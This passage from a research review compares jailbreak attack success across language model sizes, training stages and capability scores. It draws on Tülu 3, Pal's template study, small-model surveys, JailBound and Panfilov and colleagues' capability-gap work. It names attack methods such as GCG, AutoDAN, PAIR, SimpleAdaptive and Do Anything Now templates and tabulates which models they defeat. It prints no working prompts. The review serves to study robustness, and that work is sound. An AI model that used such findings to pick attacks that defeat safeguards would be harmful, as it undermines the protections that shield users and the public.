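Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, published their training data and code along with the models, so outsiders can see what changed between sizes. They started from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models and trained each one in three stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning. The second was preference training, using a method that learns directly from pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward model. The third was reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems.

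They measured safety by averaging scores on six tests. Four contain only or mostly harmful prompts and measure how often the model refuses. The other two, XSTest and WildJailbreak, also include harmless prompts that the model should answer. They judged responses with WildGuard, the open classifier that Chang and colleagues also used. Scores are percentages of correct responses, so higher is better, unlike with ASR.

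The table gives the average at each stage, then the averages for two other sets of chat models built on the same Llama 3.1 base models. Ai2 ran all of these tests, so only the Tülu 3 scores are self-reported.

| Model | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 after supervised fine-tuning | 93.1 | 94.4 | 87.7 |
| Tülu 3 after preference training | 87.2 | 89.0 | 85.5 |
| Tülu 3, finished | 85.5 | 88.3 | 86.7 |
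| Llama 3.1, Meta's own chat models | 75.2 | 76.5 | 86.8 |
| Hermes 3, from Nous Research | not given | 57.9 | 65.8 |

The finished Tülu 3 models differ by at most 2.8 points, and the largest scores between the other two. At 70B, changing only the fine-tuning moves the score by about 30 points, from 57.9 for Hermes 3 to 88.3 for Tülu 3. HarmBench found the same pattern among older and much smaller fine-tunes of Llama 2.

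The 2.8-point gap between the 8B and 70B models could also be due to chance, given how much separate pretraining runs differed in Chang and colleagues' experiment.

The gap between the two sizes is much larger for Meta's own chat models, with the 405B model scoring 10 points above the 70B model. Hermes 3 also scores about 8 points higher at 405B than at 70B. Tülu 3 scores slightly lower at 405B, so the larger base model doesn't produce a safer chat model under every recipe.

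The Tülu 3 recipe wasn't quite the same at 405B, so the comparison between the 8B and 70B models is cleaner. For the 405B model, Ai2 had less computing power to spare for trying out settings and used a lower learning rate, so each training example changed the model less. Lambert and colleagues describe lowering the learning rate for larger models as training them with a "lighter touch". This may be why the 405B model scored 7 points lower than the 70B model after supervised fine-tuning. The 405B model also had its own mixture of preference data, and its reinforcement learning used only mathematics problems and stopped early, after 75 steps.

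#### What happened at each stage

Supervised fine-tuning gave the best safety average at all three sizes, and the later training stages lowered it. The losses were concentrated in jailbreaks. On Do Anything Now, a set of 300 prompts that place HarmBench requests in published jailbreak templates, the 8B model's safety score fell from 88.3% after supervised fine-tuning to 62.0% after the final stage, and the 70B model's fell from 93.7% to 67.7%. The drops were nearly the same at both sizes, 26.3 points for the 8B model and 26.0 for the 70B.

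XSTest scores rose slightly over the same stages, to 93.3% at 8B and 92.4% at 70B, so the later stages didn't make the models worse at telling plainly worded harmful requests from harmless ones. The preference training may have made them more willing to follow instructions, including those in a jailbreak template. OLMo 2 1B, another Ai2 model, also became easier to jailbreak during later training.

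Safety data did little harm to other skills. When Ai2 left it out of the 8B model's supervised fine-tuning, the average score on general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding and instruction following fell slightly, from 64.1 to 63.7. Meta likewise found that Llama 2's helpfulness scores stayed level when safety data was added. If a small model needs more safety data than a large one, the extra data is more likely to cause false refusals than to reduce the model's abilities.

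#### The same tests on three families

Ai2 also tested the chat models from Meta and Alibaba at about the same sizes. The table gives each score at 7B or 8B, then at 70B or 72B.

| Test | Tülu 3 | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, direct requests | 94.7 / 97.8 | 82.8 / 80.6 | 84.1 / 86.3 |
| XSTest | 93.3 / 92.4 | 92.7 / 87.1 | 91.8 / 93.6 |
| WildGuardTest | 98.5 / 98.9 | 86.2 / 81.3 | 85.0 / 93.1 |
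| JailbreakTrigger | 85.5 / 86.7 | 78.8 / 71.0 | 71.0 / 89.8 |
| Do Anything Now | 62.0 / 67.7 | 45.0 / 80.0 | 61.7 / 93.3 |
| WildJailbreak | 78.8 / 86.2 | 65.6 / 59.2 | 56.2 / 66.0 |
| Average | 85.5 / 88.3 | 75.2 / 76.5 | 75.0 / 87.0 |

The larger Qwen2.5 chat model did better than the smaller one on every safety test, and its average was 12 points higher. Alibaba may have trained the two models differently, so size alone may not explain the gap. Li and colleagues found that larger Qwen models were less safe, but their larger Qwen2.5 models were base models without safety training.

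Llama 3.1 has almost the same average at 8B and 70B, but only because the 70B model's large gain on one test offsets its lower scores on the other five. Its deficits on XSTest (5.6 points) and JailbreakTrigger (7.8 points) exceed the margins of error of about 4 and 6 points. But it scored 35 points higher than the 8B model on Do Anything Now. Without that test, the 70B model's average would be 75.8 and the 8B model's 81.2.

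Meta's use of a higher proportion of safety data at 8B could explain why the smaller model did better on most of the tests, but not why it did far worse on Do Anything Now. Perhaps the 70B model was better at recognizing widely published templates, or Meta included more of them in the 70B model's training. Either way, the larger model would look much safer in a test that used only those templates, but less safe in one that used only JailbreakTrigger, which has 13 other attack methods.

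In Tülu 3, where the recipe was closest to constant, the larger model did better on five of the six tests, mostly by small amounts. The 5.7-point gap on Do Anything Now is within its margin of error of about 8 points, and the gaps on WildGuardTest and JailbreakTrigger are about a point or less. The clearest difference is on WildJailbreak, where the 70B model scored 7.4 points higher, well outside the margin of error. That test contains both disguised harmful requests and harmless requests that resemble them, so the result fits Meta's claim that larger models are better at separating the two. But the 70B model did no better on XSTest, which also requires separating harmful from harmless prompts, so a larger size may help only when the prompts are complicated.

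Ai2 kept a set of unseen tests for every skill except safety, so it saw the results of all six safety tests while developing the recipe. The Tülu 3 scores therefore probably overstate how well the models would resist new attacks. Chang and colleagues found that WildGuard raises many false alarms, which could also affect the scores. These problems matter less for comparing models within the family, provided they affect each size about equally.

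The HarmBench row includes requests for copyrighted text, which made larger models look less safe in the original benchmark because they had memorized more of it. Meta also found that larger models memorize more. Given passages from the English training data, the 8B Llama 3 base model reproduced the next 50 words or word fragments exactly in 0.26% of cases, the 70B model in 0.60%, and the 405B model in 1.13%. But in Ai2's version, WildGuard checks only whether a model refused, so memorizing more text doesn't make the larger models look less safe.

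Ai2 used XSTest again in *Olmo 3* (2025), its report on a later open model family. The results show how much training can matter among models of nearly the same size. Among reasoning models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, scores ranged from 59.5% for OpenThinker3 7B to 94.2% for Qwen3 VL 8B. Olmo 3 Think 7B scored 90.9%, and the 7B Qwen model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 scored 68.4%. The 35-point range is several times larger than the gap between models within any of the three families above on the same test.

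### Adversarial training at different sizes

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* compares the effect of training in a more controlled way. The researchers attacked Alibaba's Qwen2.5 chat models from 0.5B to 14B with GCG, without adding any defense, and the ASR fell steadily as size increased. They counted only harmful requests that the model had refused when asked plainly, so the smallest model's many failures on plain requests don't account for the trend. They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5 base models to classify text, with no safety training. Larger models seemed more robust at judging film reviews and choosing the more harmless of two conversations, but not at detecting spam. The researchers suggest that the chat models' steadier trend comes from safety training, because larger models learn more from each example. The test can't rule out that Alibaba also trained the sizes differently.

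They then gave classifiers of different sizes the same adversarial training. In each round, they attacked the current model, added 200 successful or attempted attacks to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. On several tasks, the ASR fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and with enough rounds it fell below 5% at every size. An earlier version of the work, *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (Howe, Zając and colleagues, 2024), found that without adversarial training, chance differences between training runs could outweigh the effect of doubling a model's size, and sometimes of increasing it tenfold. Adversarial training made the advantage of larger models much more consistent. Classifiers don't have to refuse anything, so these results apply only indirectly to jailbreaks, but they agree with Meta's experience that a smaller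 model can become about as robust as a larger one if it gets more safety training.

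## Studies that follow a family from very small to very large models

Most of the comparisons so far start at 7B or 8B parameters. Developers now also release chat models with half a billion parameters or fewer, so researchers can compare models in the same family that differ in size by a factor of 100 or more. Over that range, one study found that jailbreaks work far less often on the largest models, while others found the opposite in some of the same families. The result depends largely on the attack, since larger models usually refuse plain requests more often, but several elaborate attacks work better on them.

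### From 0.5B to 72B with the same templates

*Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (Pal, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher that began at a hackathon, found the steepest fall in attack success as model size increased. Pal tested twelve models, the largest with 671B parameters, on the same 400 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, 80 on each of five topics. Each model received the requests first plainly and then inside published jailbreak templates, for a total of 800 prompts.

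The table gives the ASR in percent for the ten open models. The other two were closed Gemini models from Google.

| Model | Direct request | Published templates | Log-odds shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 11.8 | 70.8 | 2.90 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.8 | 51.2 | 2.39 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.8 | 12.6 | 2.06 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.0 | 65.6 | 2.30 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.6 | 53.8 | 2.28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.4 | 17.4 | 1.79 |
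| Gemma 2 2B | 16.8 | 65.2 | 2.23 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 3.8B | 4.8 | 25.4 | 1.91 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, 47B | 6.0 | 41.0 | 2.39 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 671B | 1.8 | 12.0 | 2.01 |

With templates, the ASR fell at every step up in size in both the Qwen and Llama families. The smallest drop was 11.8 points, well above the margin of error of about 7 points, so sampling error can't explain the drops.

The last column shows how much the templates helped. They raised the ASR of Qwen2.5 7B by 42 points and that of the 72B model by only 11, as if they did four times as much damage to the smaller model. But percentage points are misleading when two models start from such different levels. Pal therefore compares odds, the number of successes per failure:

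shift = ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂)) − ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁))

For Qwen2.5 7B, the attack success rate (ASR) was 8.8% for direct requests and 51.2% with templates, which correspond to odds of 0.096 and 1.05. The templates therefore multiplied the odds of success by about 10.9, a shift of 2.39 in log-odds (the natural logarithm of 10.9). For the 72B model, they multiplied the odds by 7.9, a shift of 2.06. By this measure, the templates were only slightly more effective against the smaller model.

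All twelve shifts lie between 1.7 and 2.9. The six models below 8B average 2.33 and the other six 2.00, but this gap would nearly vanish if the judge wrongly scored just 1% of harmless replies as successes. So the templates weakened models of every size by roughly the same factor, and most of the larger models' advantage was already there with direct requests. On the log-odds scale, the gap between the smallest and largest Qwen models under direct requests is about 70% of the gap under templates. For Llama it is about 77%. (These shares are rough, since an ASR of 1.8% corresponds to only seven replies.)

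A test with plain requests ranks these models in nearly the right order but makes all of them look much safer than they are.

### Phi-3.5-mini and Mixtral

Two models don't fit the trend. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini had an ASR of 25.4% with templates. That is less than half the ASR of Llama 3.2 3B or Gemma 2 2B, and 26 points below that of Qwen2.5 7B, which has almost twice as many parameters as Phi-3.5-mini. Mixtral had an ASR of 41.0%, much closer to that of Qwen2.5 7B than to that of either 70B-class model.

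Mixtral is less of an outlier if size is measured by the parameters it uses for each token, about 13B of its 47B. By this measure, it falls between the 7B and 70B models in both size and attack success rate. Its mixture-of-experts design alone does not explain its weakness, because DeepSeek-V3 has the same kind of design and was among the most robust models tested. Mixtral is also the oldest of the twelve models, so its safety training may be out of date.

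Phi-3.5-mini's result is harder to interpret. Many replies from small models were neither clear refusals nor clear answers. To check how much these confused replies could matter, Pal subtracted their share from each model's ASR. This lowers Phi-3.5-mini's ASR to 16.2%, about level with Llama 3.1 70B, and Pal concludes that its lead over models of similar size disappears. But after the same subtraction, its ASR is still at least 20 points lower than those of Llama 3.2 3B (36.4%) and Gemma 2 2B (43.6%).

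A better reason for doubt is that the models used different decoding methods. Phi-3.5-mini always picked its most likely next token, while the Llama and Qwen models that Pal ran locally sampled at random. A larger survey, discussed below, had every model pick its most likely next token and found a much smaller difference between Phi-3.5-mini and its peers.

### What else changed with size

Pal ran the models below 8B on a free graphics processor, storing each weight in 4 bits to save memory. The larger open models were too big to run this way, so Pal used OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to whichever company hosts the model. The large models differed from the small ones in numerical precision and sampling settings, and the hosts may also have filtered harmful requests. Pal did not run any model both ways, which would have shown how much these differences matter.

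The Llama comparison also mixes two generations, with 1B and 3B models from Llama 3.2 and a 70B model from Llama 3.1. The Qwen2.5 models are better evidence because they all come from one generation.

The confused replies make these problems more serious. They account for 31.1% of Qwen2.5 0.5B's replies to the templates, 12.3% of the 7B model's and 1.4% of the 72B model's. After Pal's subtraction, the ASRs are 39.7% at 0.5B, 38.9% at 7B and 11.2% at 72B. The subtraction is deliberately harsh, because some confused replies did contain harmful material. On the adjusted figures, the ASR barely changes between 0.5B and 7B, a fourteenfold increase in size with the same set-up. Almost all of the drop comes between the 7B model, which was run locally, and the 72B model, which was hosted.

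Other evidence suggests that the set-up is not the whole explanation. In the Tülu 3 study, Lambert and colleagues also tested models on published templates. The largest Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models tested scored more than 30 points higher than the 7B and 8B models of the same generation, nearly as large a gap as in Pal's test. But Llama 3.1 70B did worse than the 8B model on most of the study's other tests, so its advantage may be limited to well-known templates.

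Pal offers four possible reasons why HarmBench, with models from 7B to 70B, showed no such trend: it included attacks that adapt to the target, it lacked very small models, its Llama models were all from one generation, and it used the same decoding throughout. The lack of very small models can't be the main reason, because Qwen's largest fall was between 7B and 72B. The type of attack isn't enough to explain the difference either, because HarmBench's attacks included fixed templates, which worked more often on Qwen 72B Chat than on Qwen 7B Chat. Qwen 72B Chat dates from 2023 and Qwen2.5 from 2024, so Alibaba may have trained the later 72B model against templates that had become well known, though nobody outside the company can check this.

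### Surveys of small models

*Behind the Tip of Efficiency* (Yi, Cong and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models below 4B and three at 7B or 8B, using five sets of direct requests and five jailbreak methods. Larger models were slightly safer on direct requests, and the relationship was stronger under jailbreaks. But size was clearly not the main factor on direct requests. Qwen2.5 1.5B and 3B scored about the same, while TinyLlama, an independently developed 1.1B model, complied far more often than Llama 3.2 1B or MiniCPM 1B.

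The type of attack also changed which small models looked safe. The MiniCPM and Phi models resisted GCG well, but MiniCPM was weak against an attack that draws words as pictures made of text characters, and Phi was weak against requests in other languages. Under GCG, Qwen2.5 3B had an attack success rate of 80%, compared with 38% for a MiniCPM model about a third its size.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, ran a much larger survey of 59 models with 135 million to 5 billion parameters, plus two larger models for comparison, Qwen3 14B and StableLM 2 12B. They tested each model on 70 harmful requests, both directly and through 11 attacks. The models always generated the most likely next token, and the HarmBench judge scored the replies. For 61% of the small models, the average attack success rate across the 12 methods, including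 direct requests, exceeded 40%. More than a third of them complied with over half of the direct requests.

Models of almost the same size differed enormously. The table shows seven between 1.5B and 1.8B, with the ASR in percent.

| Model | Parameters | Direct request | Average of 12 methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 1.5B | 27.1 | 28.9 |
| Qwen Chat | 1.8B | 14.3 | 33.5 |
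| Fox-1 | 1.6B | 24.3 | 40.1 |
| Qwen3 | 1.7B | 24.3 | 50.4 |
| SmolLM | 1.7B | 71.4 | 58.5 |
| H2O-Danube Chat | 1.8B | 60.0 | 62.7 |
| StableLM 2 Chat | 1.6B | 75.7 | 68.0 |

The averages span 39 points. The average fell by 17 points from 1.6B to 12B for StableLM 2, and by 5 points from 0.6B to 14B for Qwen3. Fine-tuning alone can produce a comparable gap. MiniCPM 2B averaged 41.7% after supervised fine-tuning, while a version with an added stage of preference training averaged 60.5%. Seven successive releases of TinyLlama, all at 1.1B, ranged from 25.7% to 58.8%.

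Across the 59 models, Wang and colleagues found almost no correlation between size and average ASR (0.11 on a scale from −1 to 1, p = 0.51). This conflicts with the stronger relationship that Yi and colleagues reported under jailbreaks. Wang and colleagues' survey deserves more weight because it has more than three times as many models and twice as many attacks. Neither correlation isolates the effect of size, though, because both pool models from different developers.

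The surveys also raise doubts about some of Pal's results. From Llama 3.2 1B to 3B, the average ASR in the larger survey rose from 29.1% to 39.3%, whereas Pal's ASR with templates fell by 12 points. With only 70 requests, the rise could be due to chance. But chance can't explain why templates written by people worked on Llama 3.2 1B only 7.4% of the time in the survey and 65.6% of the time in Pal's test, when direct requests worked about equally often in both (21.4% and 16.0%). The choice of templates, the judge, the 4-bit weights and the random sampling could all have contributed to this gap.

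The survey does not reproduce Phi-3.5-mini's large lead either. The model's average ASR was 36.1%, close to 39.3% for Llama 3.2 3B and 38.4% for Gemma 2 2B. On human-written templates alone, its ASR was 28.0%, worse than Llama 3.2 3B's 16.9%.

A high ASR for a very small model may also overstate the danger. Models in several families often repeated themselves when they complied. TinyLlama, for example, answered one request for violent instructions by repeating a generic phrase, which counted as a success but would have been of little use to an attacker.

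### Attacks that work better on larger siblings

The pooled correlation is near zero, but it combines effects in both directions. Wang and colleagues found that larger models were significantly easier to jailbreak with two of the attacks. The correlation with size was 0.44 for AutoDAN, which evolves human-written templates, and 0.50 for SimpleAdaptive, which adds searched text to a long template.

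The same split appears within families, whose models share a developer and generation. The table lists the ASR in percent from the smallest model to the largest.

| Method | Qwen3, 0.6B / 1.7B / 4B / 14B | StableLM 2 Chat, 1.6B / 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 35.7 / 24.3 / 22.9 / 20.0 | 75.7 / 18.6 |
| Human jailbreaks | 17.4 / 36.0 / 26.6 / 21.1 | 59.1 / 53.1 |
| PAIR | 78.6 / 84.3 / 72.9 / 72.9 | 84.3 / 75.7 |
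| AutoDAN | 48.6 / 70.0 / 48.6 / 10.0 | 65.7 / 85.7 |
| SimpleAdaptive | 41.4 / 60.0 / 70.0 / 95.7 | 80.0 / 94.3 |

The larger StableLM model complied with direct requests only a quarter as often as the smaller one, but AutoDAN and SimpleAdaptive both worked on it more often. In Qwen3, compliance with direct requests fell steadily with size while SimpleAdaptive's success more than doubled. Most of these differences between the smallest and largest models are larger than the margin of error, which is at most 17 points with 70 requests. Elaborate attacks don't always work better on larger models, though, since AutoDAN worked on Qwen3 14B only 10% of the time.

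*Turning Logic Against Itself* (Sachdeva, Hazra and Gurevych, 2025) reports a more uniform result for an attack that relies on a model's reasoning ability. The larger model was easier to attack in Llama 2 Chat (7B and 70B), Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B), Gemma 2 (9B and 27B) and Phi-3 (mini and medium). Attack success was higher by an average of about 12, 8 and 10 points on three sets of requests, though these averages also appear to include a pair of closed GPT models.

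Each set had only 50 requests, so a single pair would need a gap of almost 20 points to exceed its margin of error. The agreement in direction is more informative, because all five pairs would move the same way about one time in 16 if size made no difference. This evidence is suggestive but not strong, and it covers a single attack.

Token search attacks can also work better on larger models. Pal cites a study of models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 in which the success rate of GCG, a token search attack, rose from about 33% at 1.5B parameters to 55% at 32B. Both models are built on Qwen2.5, but the smaller one started from a version specialized for mathematics, so they differ in more than size.

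Some attacks succeed so often that ASR is nearly the same at every model size. *Intent-Hiding Jailbreaks* (2026) reports success rates of 99%, 96% and 97% on Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B. Larger models can still take more effort to break. The attack in *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) broke all 40 models tested, but it needed an average of about 2 rounds of search for Qwen2.5 0.5B and 56 for the 32B model. Larger models in other families generally took more rounds too. A test limited to 20 rounds could therefore have reported that the larger Qwen models were safer.

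### When the middle sizes are weakest

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *JailBound* that the attack success rate (ASR) rises and then falls with model size in three families, a pattern that a comparison of only two sizes can't detect. They tested 46 models with an automated attack, preparing it separately on the weights of each open model. The table gives the ASR in percent for the more successful of the attack's two versions.

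| Family | ASR by size |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B: 38.4; 1.5B: 19.8; 3B: 51.2; 7B: 57.8; 14B: 71.6; 32B: 26.4 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.8B: 28.2; 4B: 52.4; 9B: 71.6; 27B: 45.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 1B: 24.4; 4B: 46.0; 12B: 65.4; 27B: 37.4 |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 1B: 31.4; 3B: 44.6; 8B: 61.2; 11B: 65.0 |
| Vicuna | 7B: 54.0; 13B: 58.4; 33B: 63.0 |

The attack success rate peaks at 14B in Qwen2.5, 9B in Qwen3.5 and 12B in Gemma 3. The original table also lists a 9B Gemma 3, a size Google did not release, so it may be a Gemma 2 model. In Llama and Vicuna, the rate rises with each increase in size, but the models in these families differ in more than size. Meta made the 11B Llama by adding image-processing layers to the 8B model, and the 33B Vicuna has an older base model than the other two.

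In these results, Qwen2.5 looks much less safe at 14B than at 7B, and much safer at 32B than at either. If these results are right, a study that compares only two sizes could reach a different conclusion depending on which two it uses. Qwen2.5 0.5B was also harder to attack than the 7B model, which reverses Pal's order.

Jailbreak success in the Qwen2.5 family peaks at 14B, and Wu and colleagues' search might have suited that model unusually well because they compared the search's variants on it. Their starting prompts don't seem to have suited it unusually well, although they wrote them with a fine-tuned copy of the same model. Before any search, those prompts worked slightly less often on the 14B model (16.4%) than on the 7B model (18.8%).

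A more serious problem is that the difference between the two versions of the search is identical for many models. The full table gives results for both versions on 37 open models, and for 21 of them the two ASRs differ by exactly 14.4 points. For another five, including every Gemma model except the smallest, the difference is exactly 15.2 points. Success rates measured separately would almost never differ by the same amount this often, even if one version were consistently better. The paper also gives no error bars. Until someone explains the pattern or repeats the tests, these results are weak evidence about size.

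### Why size might help or hurt

The most common explanation for larger models in a family being easier to jailbreak is that they follow complicated instructions better, including those in a jailbreak. Wang and colleagues tested part of this idea by having a language model rate how relevant each reply was to the harmful request. The families that seemed most resistant to elaborate attacks gave the least relevant replies. MobiLlama, which comes in 0.5B and 1B sizes, complied with more than half of direct requests, but a multi-turn attack worked on it less than 10% of the time, apparently because it lost track of the attacker's request.

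That is good evidence that attacks can fail on very small models because the models don't understand them. It doesn't show that poor comprehension also explains why more attacks succeed on a 70B model than on the 8B model from the same family, since the 8B model can already follow most instructions. Sachdeva and colleagues proposed this explanation for their results but did not test it.

Larger siblings may also do better on plain requests because they recognize harm more reliably, as Meta suggested for Llama 3. Pal looked for signs of this in two models by measuring how much their internal activity differed between refusing and complying. In Phi-3.5-mini, the difference fell from 6.8 standard deviations with direct requests to 4.0 with templates. In Qwen2.5 0.5B, it fell from 1.6 to 0.4, so the two states became almost indistinguishable. This fits the explanation, but the two models come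 from different developers and had different safety training, so a comparison of siblings would be more informative.

Newer safety data could also explain Mixtral's weakness, but none of these studies tested that. It can't easily explain the Qwen2.5 results, because Alibaba released the three sizes Pal tested in the same generation, though it may still have trained them differently.

Better understanding and better recognition of harm could both play a role, making a model easier to attack as it learned to follow elaborate prompts, then harder to attack once it could also recognize their harmful purpose. Wu and colleagues suggest something like this for their middle-sized models, but they did not test it either. The idea could also fit almost any pattern, since the turning point could differ for every family and attack.

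The table groups the results by model family. The tests in which larger models did better than smaller ones in the same family mostly used direct requests or published templates, while the tests in which they did worse mostly used more elaborate attacks.

| Family | Larger sibling harder to attack | Larger sibling easier to attack |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | None in these studies | Sachdeva and colleagues: reasoning attack, 7B to 70B |
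| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | Pal: published templates, 1B to 70B. Lambert and colleagues: published templates, 8B to 70B | Sachdeva and colleagues: reasoning attack, 8B to 70B. Wang and colleagues: average of 12 methods, 1B to 3B. Wu and colleagues: search on each model, 1B to 11B |
| Qwen2.5 | Pal: published templates, 0.5B to 72B. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack*: more rounds of search, 0.5B to 32B. Wu and colleagues: search on each model, 14B to 32B | Wu and colleagues: search on each model, 1.5B to 14B |
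| Qwen3 | Wang and colleagues: direct requests, 0.6B to 14B | Wang and colleagues: SimpleAdaptive, 0.6B to 14B |
| Qwen3.5 | Wu and colleagues: search on each model, 9B to 27B | Wu and colleagues: search on each model, 0.8B to 9B |
| Gemma 2 | None in these studies | Sachdeva and colleagues: reasoning attack, 9B to 27B |
| Gemma 3 | Wu and colleagues: search on each model, 12B to 27B | Wu and colleagues: search on each model, 1B to 12B |
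| Phi-3 | None in these studies | Sachdeva and colleagues: reasoning attack, mini to medium |
| StableLM 2 | Wang and colleagues: direct requests, 1.6B to 12B | Wang and colleagues: AutoDAN and SimpleAdaptive, 1.6B to 12B |
| Vicuna | None in these studies | Wu and colleagues: search on each model, 7B to 33B |

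## Statistical models of robustness against capability

Parameter count is a crude measure of what a model can do, which may be one reason why studies of size disagree. Some researchers have instead compared jailbreak success with a capability score, which is a model's result on general tests of knowledge and reasoning. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov et al., 2025) found that more capable models were harder to jailbreak with LLM-driven attacks, after excluding four unusually robust Llama models. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) found a weak tendency for more capable models to be easier to jailbreak with fixed prompts. Neither study can separate the effect of capability from that of safety training, because developers have usually changed both at once.

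### Why use a capability score

Two models with the same number of parameters can differ greatly in ability if one was trained on more or better data. Ren and colleagues measured the ability of 26 open chat models using twelve tests, including mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. They put the results on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. That combination captured 70.8% of the variation in the results, and they used it as the capability score. A score of zero is the average of the 26 models.

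| Chat model | Capability score |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 4.58 |
| Falcon 180B | 2.59 |
| Llama 2 70B | 1.21 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.10 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 0.72 |
| Falcon 40B | 0.54 |
| Llama 2 7B | −1.86 |

Llama 3 8B scored almost as high as Llama 2 70B with about a ninth of the parameters, and Mistral 7B scored higher than Falcon 40B. A capability score also lets researchers include closed models, whose developers rarely publish parameter counts.

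Within a family, though, the capability score mostly follows size. Ren and colleagues tested eight Qwen1.5 chat models from 0.5B to 110B, and the only pair out of order was 32B (0.93) and 72B (0.76). Replacing size with capability therefore changes comparisons between families and generations much more than comparisons within a family. HarmBench found no trend with size within families, so it probably had no trend with capability within them either.

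### The capability gap

Panfilov and colleagues tested more than 600 pairs of models, in which one model attacked the other. The 29 targets were closed models and members of the Llama 2, Llama 3, Vicuna, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families, and all had the same system prompt. Each attacker tried to get its target to carry out 50 HarmBench requests, and a request counted as a success if any of up to 25 attempts worked. The first version of the paper, from May 2025, was titled *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*. In the February 2026 revision, published at the machine learning conference ICLR, the researchers call the results "trends".

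Allowing 25 attempts widens the differences between targets. If attempts were independent, a target that complied 1% of the time would have an ASR of 22%, and one that complied 5% of the time would have an ASR of 72%. (Real attempts aren't independent, because the attacker learns from earlier replies.)

The result of an LLM-driven attack may depend on which of the two models is more capable. Panfilov and colleagues measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, and calculated a capability gap for each pair:

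gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score), where logit(s) = ln(s / (1 − s))

This is the same log-odds scale that Pal used. A positive gap means that the attacker is more capable than the target. For each target, they then fitted a line to the results of all its attackers:

logit(ASR) = a × gap + b

The slope a describes how much the target's ASR depends on the attacker's capability. The intercept b gives the target's ASR against an equally capable attacker, and so measures robustness after allowing for capability.

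Suppose, using invented numbers, that two targets each score 50% on MMLU-Pro and have a slope of 2. Target A has an intercept of 0, and target B, which had more safety training, has an intercept of −2. An attacker that scores 75% has odds of 3 to 1, so its gap is ln 3, or 1.10. Multiplying by 2 gives a logit of 2.20 for target A, which is an ASR of 90%.

| Attacker's score | Gap | ASR on target A | ASR on target B |
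|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.10 | 90% | 55% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 12% |
| 25% | −1.10 | 10% | 1.5% |

In the real results too, more capable attackers succeeded more often, and attack success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. An attacker's success also correlated with its scores on the social science parts of MMLU-Pro, so Panfilov and colleagues recommend that developers measure how persuasive and manipulative their models are.

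The lines fit individual targets only moderately well, with an average R² (the share of variation in results that a line accounts for) of 0.64. Some of the scatter is sampling error, since an ASR of 60% on 50 requests has a margin of error of about 14 points either way.

The capability gap complicates comparisons between siblings, because most benchmarks use the same attacker for every target. HarmBench, for example, used Mixtral 8x7B throughout. If target A had a larger sibling with the same slope and intercept but an MMLU-Pro score of 75%, the attacker that scores 50% would succeed against the sibling only 10% of the time, compared with 50% for target A. Yet an attacker as capable as the sibling would succeed half the time. The larger model would look much safer only because the benchmark's attacker was much less capable than it.

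### The early Llama models

Panfilov and colleagues also found that more capable targets had lower ASRs, and that capability accounted for 83% of the variation between targets (R² = 0.83). That figure excludes Llama 2 Chat 7B, 13B and 70B and Llama 3 8B, which were all more robust than their capability scores predict.

The fit is close for 25 models from several developers. If the models were independent, the 95% interval for R² would run from about 0.65 to 0.92. The true uncertainty is greater because many of the models belong to the same family or are successive releases. Still, the fit would not be this close if robustness depended only on each developer's training procedure and that procedure were unrelated to capability.

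The four exceptions are the best evidence in the study that training procedure affects robustness. Vicuna 13B and Llama 2 13B Chat have the same base model and nearly the same MMLU-Pro score, so a line fitted to capability predicts about the same ASR for both, but Llama 2 was much more robust than predicted. HarmBench found a similar difference between the two under PAIR. All three sizes of Llama 2 were exceptions, which also suggests that the cause is Meta's training rather than a peculiarity of one model.

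Because the exceptions were left out, the 0.83 describes only how well capability predicts robustness among models whose robustness was typical for their capability. It isn't evidence that capability matters more than safety training, because the excluded models are the ones on which the two predictions differ most. Someone using the line to predict a new model's ASR would also have to know in advance whether that model was an exception, as 4 of the 29 were.

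Later Llama releases lost this advantage and are about as robust as their scores predict. However, Niloy and Rahaman measured nearly equal ASRs for Llama 3 8B (17.2%) and Llama 3.1 8B (18.4%) in the revised version of their seven-model survey, which used fixed prompts. The later model may be weaker mainly against attackers that adapt to its replies, or the survey may have been too small to detect a modest change.

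### A weaker correlation in the opposite direction

Ren and colleagues examined which safety benchmarks mostly measure general capability. A developer could present progress on such a benchmark as a safety improvement when it had only built a more capable model, which they call "safetywashing". For jailbreaks, they correlated each model's capability score with the share of HarmBench attacks that failed. A positive correlation would mean that more capable models were safer. They used transfer attacks, with prompts prepared in advance.

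| Test | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | −0.182 | −0.655 |
| Human jailbreaks | −0.314 | −0.792 |
| TAP-Transfer | −0.428 | −0.787 |
| GCG-Transfer | −0.284 | −0.615 |

All of the correlations between capability and robustness are negative, so more capable models were easier to attack. Panfilov and colleagues cite these results as showing the opposite. This mistake is easy to make because most papers report successful attacks instead of failed ones.

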